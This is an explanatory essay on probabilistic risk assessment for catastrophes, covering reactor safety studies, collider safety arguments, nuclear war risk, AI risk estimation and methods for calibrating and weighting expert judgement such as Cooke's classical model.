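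The accident at Three Mile Island happened ten weeks later. After a minor disturbance, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Operators misunderstood what was happening and turned down the emergency cooling. Lewis and colleagues had pointed out that the study identified disturbances, small leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. The study had also found that a faulty arrangement of valves was the largest contributor to risk at one type of reactor, and engineers had already corrected it. PRA was therefore useful for finding weak points, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

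Users of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) later improved both how they carried it out and how they reviewed it. In 1989 the NRC published a draft of its successor study, which covered five plants, and commissioned a peer review of the methods and conclusions. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) recounts that the agency also returned to probabilistic calculations after the Challenger accident. The Shuttle's history suggests that PRA would have given a much more accurate estimate of the risk than NASA's managers did, although adoption by two agencies doesn't prove that the method is accurate.

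The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, questioned whether PRA could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. For any estimate below that limit, analysts had to rely on the calculation alone. His doubt matters more for catastrophes than for pump failures, because anyone who claims that an unprecedented catastrophe is extremely unlikely must also rely on calculation alone.

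### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that in systems run by software and large organisations, every part can work as specified and the combination can still be deadly. For these systems, she rejects the assumption in the pump example that accidents happen because something breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999. The most likely explanation is that sensors in the landing legs produced a brief signal when the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the ground.

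Koessler and Schuett apply this objection to AI, citing Leveson and the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf. They argue that a catastrophe involving AI would depend on technical, economic, political and social factors and their interactions, so fault trees and event trees on their own may be "too simplistic". One alternative they discuss is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts using STPA identify the controls meant to keep a system safe, then work backwards from an unwanted event to find how those controls might not have the intended effect. Koessler and Schuett recommend risk matrices more strongly than STPA, which is odd because a matrix doesn't represent interactions at all, though they want matrices for judging risks that other techniques have already analysed.

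Lewis and colleagues had considered a similar complaint about reactors. They replied that the trees can't be fundamentally flawed, because they are "just an implementation of logic". Analysts can put any event in a tree, including an interaction. Suppose the plant with the tank replaces its pumps' batteries with one generator, and a control program overloads the generator by starting all three pumps at once. No component has broken, but analysts can add "simultaneous start overloads generator" to the fault tree as easily as "valve sticks". The reviewers conceded that yes-or-no branches suit some events badly, since valves can leak without failing completely and fires vary in size.

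This reply is correct, but somebody has to think of the interaction before adding it to the tree, and STPA may be better for finding such interactions. Somebody also has to estimate the interaction's probability. Motors have failure rates because they wear out and engineers have counted their failures. A program doesn't wear out, and three copies of it will make the same mistake when they receive the same input. For such a mistake, β is close to 1, and the extra copies provide almost no protection.

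People who adapt PRA to software and AI therefore try to represent the connections explicitly. At nuclear plants with digital controls, one faulty controller can disable several machines, so Ma and colleagues recommend including this dependence in the logic of the plant model instead of approximating it with a general fraction such as β. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining STPA and the trees to build scenarios, then using Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation to estimate them with dependencies included. The paper acknowledges that AI models are harder to analyse than reactors, because developers train them on data instead of assembling them from designed parts, and so have no complete blueprint.

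Combining the techniques allows PRA to account for interactions, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Lewis and colleagues sensibly advised that where data are inadequate, analysts should still draw the trees to work out how an accident could unfold, and should state the limits of their knowledge without feeling pressure to put a number on everything.

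## Allowing for missing scenarios, wrong models and ignorance

An analyst can draw the fault and event trees correctly, make no arithmetic errors and still report a risk estimate that is far too low. The reasoning behind the calculation may be mistaken, the list of scenarios may be incomplete, or the analyst may know so little that a single figure hides how weak the evidence is. Good methods address each of these problems, though they cannot fully solve any of them.

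### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an expert calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. The figure holds only if the expert's reasoning is sound, and experts make mistakes more often than once in a billion arguments. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

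P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The expert has supplied only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a more precise version of the same calculation would hardly change the total. Even if the expert had proved the catastrophe impossible, so that P(X|A) was zero, the total would still be about one in a million.

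The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. Adding one in a million to the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would raise it by only 2%. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so a flawed argument is more likely to have understated the risk than exaggerated it.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk assessment into those of theory, mathematical model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a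 calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Monte Carlo simulation would not have caught any of these errors, because it varies the inputs without checking the theory, model or calculation.

If T, M and C mean that the theory, model and calculation are each good enough, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If each of the argument's three stages has a one in 1,000 chance of failure, the argument as a whole has about a three in 1,000 chance of being flawed.

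### The collider calculations

Physicists have had to make such arguments in public. In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory near New York prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), people asked whether the machine could destroy the Earth. The main worry was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the planet.

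Cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon for billions of years in collisions similar to RHIC's, and the Moon is still there. But a strangelet made that way would move fast and probably break up, while RHIC's head-on collisions could leave one almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore found that the Moon's survival limited the risk only to about one in a thousand over five years. They then considered collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which would have produced slower strangelets that ended up inside stars and destroyed them in something like a supernova. From the observed rate of supernovae, they calculated that the risk over RHIC's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this limit "safe and stringent".

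Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied that limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Kent also looked at British rules on nuclear waste, which tolerate at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people. Applying the same standard to a risk of killing everyone alive would require a yearly probability below about 10⁻¹⁵, even without counting future generations.

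Álvaro De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His complaint would be fair if Kent had predicted 120 deaths, but Kent stressed that the limit was only a ceiling and that the true risk might be zero. A ceiling is sufficient reassurance only if we would accept a risk that high, and Kent's multiplication helps us judge whether we would.

Another group of physicists, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gave a better reply in the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Their first draft had described limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but they withdrew this after Kent's criticism. In the revision, they declined to say what risk would be acceptable and relied mainly on theory. A disaster required strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) to survive,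 the lumps to be negatively charged, and collisions to produce them. They thought each condition unlikely, and they expected RHIC to be less likely to make strangelets than lower-energy machines that were already running.

Jaffe and colleagues also conceded that the astronomical argument could fail. For example, a strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space before it reached a star, but might still do harm at RHIC. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described this as a considerable shift of ground. In terms of the formula, Jaffe and colleagues were arguing that P(X|not A) is tiny because the theoretical argument still holds if the astronomical one fails.

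That works only if the two arguments fail independently. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if one flaw in twenty affects both, as with the shared failures of the backup pumps, the chance rises to about 1 in 20,000. Kent suspected such a connection because the astronomical limits also depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

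The argument about black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) went through more versions. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, if space had extra dimensions. In 2003, CERN reported that any such black hole would evaporate at once by Hawking radiation, which no experiment had confirmed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned more work.

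In the resulting *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected any black holes to evaporate, but they also considered what would happen if they didn't. Most would then carry an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which have survived. If the black holes were neutral as well, they would either grow too slowly to matter for billions of years or grow so fast that those made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars such as white dwarfs, which we still see. The researchers concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

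Ord and colleagues praised this structure, since each layer matters only if the previous one fails, but thought the review should not settle the question. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. The physicists could have argued that a flaw in one layer might leave the others intact, and that dangerous black holes would also require extra dimensions, which nobody has found. But someone needed to make that argument and estimate how much the layers depended on the same physics.

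The LHC has since run for years without disaster, but a clean record can't distinguish between risks this small.

### Where do the numbers for a flawed argument come from?

Ord and colleagues used error rates from other fields. Journals retract few papers, but a statistical study of biomedical research estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would need to be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* uses the same kind of evidence to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the LHC's safety assessment.

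These rates are only loosely relevant. Most of the statistical errors came from rounding and copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion, but retraction rates leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. An argument's length is a more direct guide to its chance of error. The supernova argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

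The record of collider safety arguments is even more relevant, and it contains many mistakes. The 1999 assurance about black holes was wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although their limit on the risk allowed the Earth's destruction to be likely over that period. Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case had left out the survivorship problem. Kent misstated one of the physicists' limits by a factor of two and corrected the error only in 2015, twelve years later.

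None of these corrections gave good reason to think the colliders were dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom's new limit, one in a trillion a year, was even lower than the supernova limit. So for this kind of argument, P(not A) seems much higher than one in 1,000, while P(X|not A) may be very low. The total depends on their product, which we can't determine from the record.

One way to think about P(X|not A) is as the probability we would give the catastrophe if we had never heard the argument. This also helps with the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as risky as dropping it. There is more reason for caution with a machine designed to create conditions that physicists have not studied before.

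People can also mistake made-up inputs for real estimates. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical work at Los Alamos, suggested that Compton had invented it "off the top of his head".

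The formula is therefore more useful for testing extreme confidence than for producing estimates. Meeting Kent's standard of 10⁻¹⁵ with an argument that has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed would require P(X|not A) to be below 10⁻¹². No calculation alone can support that. Doubts about the formula's inputs don't justify returning to the original figure. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the expert's one in a billion at face value. Averaging the two answers by their probabilities still gives about one in ten million, a hundred times the expert's figure.

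To reduce the chance of a flaw, they recommend that other people repeat the calculations and that assessors look for separate arguments from different theories. They also suggest appointing a "red team" that tries to show that the danger is real and a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. The teams then criticise each other's work and revise their estimates over several rounds. CERN's review did not work this way. Four of its five authors belonged to CERN's own theory division, and its first author, John Ellis, later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion".

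### Scenarios that nobody listed

Even a sound argument covers only the scenarios that its author considered. If analysts have listed the scenarios S₁ to Sₙ, then

P(catastrophe) = P(S₁ or S₂ or … or Sₙ) + P(catastrophe by an unlisted route only)

The last term can't be negative, so the listed scenarios give a lower bound, provided that analysts have not overestimated them or counted any overlap twice. Suppose three separate routes to nuclear war have yearly probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.05%. The yearly risk is then at least 0.35%, and at that rate the risk over 50 years is at least 16%. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, uses this argument to answer critics who say that probabilistic risk assessment is useless because it can't find every route. If the lower bound is already too high, there is reason to act even though the list may be incomplete.

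One way to look for missing scenarios is to study close calls. Cold War planners concentrated on a massive surprise attack, but many of the dangerous moments we know about were different. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American ships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, and its captain reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo. Another officer persuaded him to surface instead. The story came out only in 2002. In 1995, Russia briefly considered whether a Norwegian weather rocket might be an American nuclear attack. Each newly disclosed close call is a rough test of whether a list of scenarios is complete. If the list lacks that type of event, it probably lacks others too.

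In 2024 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published their second report on the subject, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*. It says a reliable analysis needs a "realistic—and in principle complete" description of how the harm could come about. But adding detail makes each scenario less likely and the list longer, so the report advises analysts to group scenarios at a level they can handle.

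Broad groups of scenarios can cover every possibility by definition. For example, any use of a nuclear weapon is either unauthorised, authorised by leaders who believe that a nuclear attack on them has begun, or authorised by leaders who don't believe this. Analysts who use these groups have to give some probability to each, including accidents, but they may still think only of a group's familiar members when they estimate its probability.

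### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a pump, an enemy studies the safety plan and looks for a way around it. Suppose smugglers with a nuclear device would succeed 40% of the time through a country's main port and 30% of the time through a smaller one. New detectors cut their chance at the main port to 10%. An analyst who assumes they will still use the main port will conclude that the risk has fallen by three quarters. If the smugglers hear about the detectors and switch ports, the risk has fallen by only one quarter.

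Scouras considers probabilistic risk assessment far less mature for problems like this, where analysts can't identify all the possible decisions in advance. The National Academies advise analysts to make each probability conditional on what both sides have already done. The Academies' first report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), describes one possible sequence. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might attack conventionally armed Chinese missiles. China uses some of the same missiles and command systems for nuclear weapons, so its leaders might think the attack was aimed at their nuclear forces and respond with nuclear weapons. Separate estimates of each side's intentions would miss this risk, because neither side intends a nuclear war at the start.

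The 2023 report concludes that there is a fundamental lack of direct evidence about nuclear war, and that analysts often have only experts' opinions for some parts of the problem. Users of an assessment therefore need to know where those opinions came from and how the experts may be biased. Analysts also can't avoid making assumptions, for example about an enemy's intentions or whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. The report asks them to state these assumptions and show how they affect the result. It also says that comparing the risk under different policies may be more useful to a decision-maker than an absolute figure. Scouras sat on the committee that wrote the report, so his broadly similar views are not independent support for it.

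For the 2024 report, the committee looked at US government practice and found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. One exception is a qualitative assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure" by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. Analysts update it daily, and officials briefed the President on it at least twice early in the Russia–Ukraine crisis. But it excludes minor conflicts, new technologies such as cyber weapons and AI, and accidental or inadvertent launches. A reassuring result would therefore not cover the risk of a launch caused by another misread weather rocket. The Defense Department's damage estimates are also incomplete, since they cover blast and some fallout but not nuclear winter or the collapse of institutions.

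### Belief, plausibility and a half-seen die

Listing more scenarios does not help much when people know almost nothing about any of them. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that people know this little about AI catastrophes. Lohn also argues that giving a single probability that AI will cause one, commonly called "P(doom)", hides this ignorance.

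Lohn asks us to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. "Belief" measures the evidence for an outcome. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our belief that a star will come up is 1/6. "Plausibility" is one minus the evidence against the outcome. Two of the six sides are blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility is our ignorance. If asked for a probability, we might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and answer 1/3.

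Experts can describe their views in the same way, using three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

| Case | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-seen die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
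| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

Both experts would tell a minister "25%", although one has all the relevant evidence and the other has almost none. Lohn also shows that two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of AI-caused extinction differed 250-fold could in theory have held the same belief, though their stated reasons suggest they did not.

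The poorly informed expert's 25% depends heavily on Lohn's formula. The formula leaves out I, which amounts to assuming that what the expert doesn't know resembles the little the expert does know. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would instead give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. For the die, an even split gives 5/12 instead of 1/3.

When experts' views are combined, the same two estimates can produce beliefs that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose two experts with independent evidence are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives a belief of 4.2%, while Yager's rule, which treats disagreement between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming. He also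 admits that experts have had less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and that nobody can yet test which is more accurate for AI catastrophes.

His practical advice doesn't depend on any of these rules. He says officials should keep asking for probabilities, but should also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Even the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who often criticizes the theory, grants that belief and plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

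### Does a decision need a single probability?

The risk analyst Terje Aven has long argued that probability alone can't describe a risk. He and his colleague Flage proposed criteria for rating the knowledge behind a probability as weak, moderate or strong. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend such ratings for tests of AI systems. An assessor might say that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information, and add that the knowledge behind this range is weak. The rating describes the state of knowledge rather than the quality of the work, so a careful assessment of a poorly understood danger can be rated weak and still be better than one with good data but hidden assumptions.

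Ratings are easier to use than belief and plausibility, but assessors may disagree about what counts as moderate, and nobody can put a rating into a calculation. Assessors can also use a rating as an excuse not to correct a bad number. By the formula of Ord and colleagues, an assessor who reports "one in a billion, weak knowledge" should raise the probability itself, because weak knowledge makes a flaw in the argument more likely.

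Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of someone's state of knowledge, have a more basic objection to both proposals. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. A buyer who cares only about the average outcome should pay for it if the chance of the loss is above 20%. A belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% don't show whether it is. But the buyer must still decide, and paying amounts to acting as if the chance were above 20%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the launch of Challenger, makes the related point that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with rough and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing also has risks.

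This seems right about the final decision, but ignorance also affects whether to decide now. Further research would not change the well-informed expert's estimate of 25%, so the buyer should pay now. But a few months of research might move the poorly informed expert's 25% to 2% or 80%, so the buyer should pay for that research first if the delay is cheap and safe.

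## Measuring and correcting errors in expert judgement

When records are insufficient, analysts ask experts to estimate quantities such as the common-failure fraction β for a new kind of pump, the chance that a safety argument contains a flaw, or the odds that smugglers will switch ports. Psychologists and risk analysts have studied the errors in such estimates for about half a century. They can correct some of these errors, but only by checking experts' answers to other questions where the truth is known.

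### Overconfidence, inconsistency and wording

A 90% range is a low and a high value that an expert thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value of an unknown quantity. If the expert's probabilities are accurate, about one true value in ten will fall outside the ranges. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies in which 516 experts gave such ranges for quantities from their own fields, such as volcanic hazards, invasive fish and food prices after Brexit. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the stated probabilities of 383 experts, or 74%. If every expert had been accurate, it would have rejected about 26. Most panels still had one or two members who passed.

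Experts usually fail this test by giving ranges that are too narrow, though they can also fail by consistently guessing too high. Rae and Alexander report that experts give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate, perhaps because experts think their knowledge of past events applies to new events.

People also answer the same question differently on different occasions. Part of this variation is random, which would explain why asking people to estimate the same thing more than once improved accuracy in some studies that Rae and Alexander cite. An analyst who interviews each expert only once can't see this inconsistency.

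The way a question is presented also affects the answer. An expert who has just estimated the death rate for driving a car will tend to put the rate for riding a motorcycle too close to it, an error called anchoring. If a briefing describes operator errors at length and mechanical failures in one line, experts tend to attribute most of the risk to operator error, when they should treat the missing detail as a reason to be less certain. Phrases such as "medium likelihood" mean different things to different people. Analysts can reduce these effects by asking for numbers, asking for upper and lower bounds before the best estimate, and letting experts look up the information they want.

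### Does knowing a subject help people estimate its risks?

There is surprisingly little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than lay people. Rae and Alexander describe a review of eight studies that compared the two groups' judgements of risk. The studies measured whether the judgements differed, not which group's were more accurate. In a separate experiment, insurance underwriters estimated death rates only slightly better than lay people did, even though they see these rates regularly at work.

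Subject knowledge helps most when a few well-understood physical laws determine the outcome. A climate scientist has a large advantage in predicting how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but a much smaller one in predicting how governments will respond. Predicting a catastrophe usually involves both kinds of question.

Experience improves estimates only when people find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day. Nobody who estimates the yearly chance of a core melt or an engineered pandemic gets feedback like this, so an expert with thirty years in the field can know a great deal about it but have almost no practice at estimating these probabilities. We should therefore rely on experts more for how an accident could happen than for how likely it is, unless someone has checked their estimates.

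### What makes an error correctable?

If an expert calls a danger "a serious concern", no later event can show that the expert was wrong. For their errors to be corrected, experts have to state probabilities for clearly defined events. They also have to record their reasons, so that a colleague can find a false premise without waiting to see whether the event happens. Analysts also have to ask some questions whose answers the experts don't know but the analysts do, or soon will. Somebody then has to compare the estimates with those answers and tell the experts, or the people using the estimates, how accurate the estimates were.

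Finally, analysts should choose a rule for using the comparison before they see the results. Otherwise they may discount whichever expert they disagree with. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that there are reasons to avoid weighting experts by anything other than performance, including their own confidence, their colleagues' opinion of them and how often other researchers cite them.

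A rule for correcting expert judgement can change the experts' estimates or the weight each expert gets. Changing the estimates is riskier, because analysts usually can't know the direction of a bias the experts share. If analysts believe a whole panel is too optimistic and multiply its risk estimates by ten, they may add an error of their own.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method of weighting experts by performance is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and colleagues introduced in the late 1980s. Nuclear authorities in Europe and the United States used it in the 1990s, and scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used it during an eruption that lasted more than twenty years.

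Cooke set out four principles for using expert judgement in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*. Scrutability means that reviewers must be able to examine the data and repeat the calculations. Empirical control means that analysts must compare the experts' estimates with observations. Neutrality means that experts get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Fairness means that analysts must not judge the experts before scoring them, so a famous professor and a junior engineer start with equal standing.

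Analysts begin by writing test questions, usually ten or more, from the experts' field. For each test question and each real one, every expert gives three numbers, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

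Once the true values are known, analysts calculate the share sᵢ that fell in each interval. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the statistic for N questions:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

It is zero when the shares match the expert's probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose that, with ten questions, 3, 3, 2 and 2 true values fall in the four intervals:

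| Interval | Expected number | Actual number | sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0.538 |
| From 5% to 50% | 4.5 | 3 | −0.122 |
| From 50% to 95% | 4.5 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 2 | 0.277 |

The last column adds up to 0.531, and multiplying by 20 gives 10.6. If the expert's probabilities were accurate and the questions independent, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the chance of a value of 10.6 or more would be about 0.014. This p-value is the expert's calibration score, and it is poor. An expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in the four intervals would score 0.83.

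The chi-square curve is only a rough guide with ten questions. A more direct check is to count how often the truth fell outside the expert's 90% range. Here it did so five times out of ten. By the binomial formula, an accurate expert would miss five or more only about once in 600 sets of ten questions.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is. For each question, analysts take the span of all the experts' quantiles and the true value, if they know it, and extend it slightly at both ends. If rᵢ is the fraction of that span covered by interval i, then in the simplest version

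information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

averaged over the questions. On a span from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one with quantiles of 45, 50 and 55 scores 1.76.

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose the poorly calibrated expert always gives the narrow ranges and the expert with a calibration score of 0.83 always gives the wide ones. Their products are 0.025 and 0.19 respectively, so without a cut-off the poorly calibrated expert gets about a ninth of the total weight, despite being far more precise. A cut-off of 0.05 reduces that weight to zero. Analysts choose the cut-off that maximises the product of calibration and information for the panel's combined distribution. Neutrality also requires a cut-off, because Cooke's proof that experts maximise their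 long-run expected score by answering honestly depends on it.

Analysts combine experts' judgements by taking a weighted average of their probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles is easier but can give badly misleading results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but which neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' ranges as possibilities.

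### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The simplest alternative to performance weighting is to give every expert the same weight. Performance weights nearly always do better on the questions used to set them, so that result is little evidence that they will do better on other questions. The quantities that experts are hired to estimate seldom become known soon enough to check, so researchers use cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the test questions and compare the two methods on the rest.

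*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) cross-validated the model on 33 studies and reviewed earlier attempts. It used 80% of the questions to set the weights and compared the methods by the product of their calibration and information scores. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the analysis to 49 studies, which include most or all of the original 33. The last column treats the studies as independent.

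| Analysis | Studies | Performance weights ahead | Chance of this many if neither method is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | 9 | 21% |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | 45 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 26 | 1 in 1,500 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 42 | 1 in 5.5 million |

Lin and Cheng found that performance weights did significantly better in their first analysis, which covered 28 studies, but not in their second, which covered 40.

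Some of these disagreements come from how performance weights were tested. Clemen, Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time and predicted its answer from the others. Colson and Cooke use a coin to show why this is unfair to performance weights. One expert says the coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If we remove one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of heads rises to 68%. We then score this forecast on the removed tail, to which it gave only a 32% chance. Removing a head produces the same error in the other direction.

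The later results are strong evidence that performance weights improve the combined score. But the classical model aims to maximise that score, and the improvement comes from precision. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither figure is alarming, but a test on two or three held-out questions can barely detect overconfidence. Someone who worries more about overconfidence than vagueness therefore has less reason to prefer performance weights.

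Combining experts' full distributions, rather than averaging their middle estimates, may matter more than weighting experts by performance. One test question asked how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, but the medians of their combined distributions were close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across 570 questions, averaging middle estimates typically produced 1.46 times the error of combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of combining them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by only about 12%. Analysts can get most of the benefit without test questions by asking experts for ranges and combining the distributions with equal weights.

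The weights can also vary greatly with the choice of test questions. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, researchers recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways of choosing 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

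Some experts are better than others, at least across the questions in one sitting. To test whether the differences were just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel a thousand times, creating imaginary experts with no consistent skill. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration should exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

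Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, started the best-known argument about whether test questions measure the right skill. According to Rae and Alexander, they hold that the questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so a person who knows little but gives suitably wide ranges could outweigh a real specialist. Cooke answers that the weights are supposed to reward calibration, and sees no reason to doubt that it carries over to the real question. A reply in the same journal, also called *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), adds that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the extensive public data on experts' performance. These data show that experts' records are not mere noise, but they don't show that calibration carries over to questions whose answers are still unknown.

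### Delphi and IDEA

In Cooke's model, experts normally don't see one another's answers. Other procedures, such as the Delphi method, let experts learn from each other before giving their final judgements. In Delphi, experts fill in a questionnaire alone, then revise their answers over several rounds as a facilitator shares the group's answers without names. Anonymity keeps a senior figure from dominating and lets experts change their answers without embarrassment.

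The Delphi method often improves accuracy, but experts can converge on a wrong answer. Hanea and colleagues conclude that the feedback experts receive needs to include each other's reasons as well as their estimates. Even then, experts who communicate only through a facilitator find it hard to clear up misunderstandings about what a question means.

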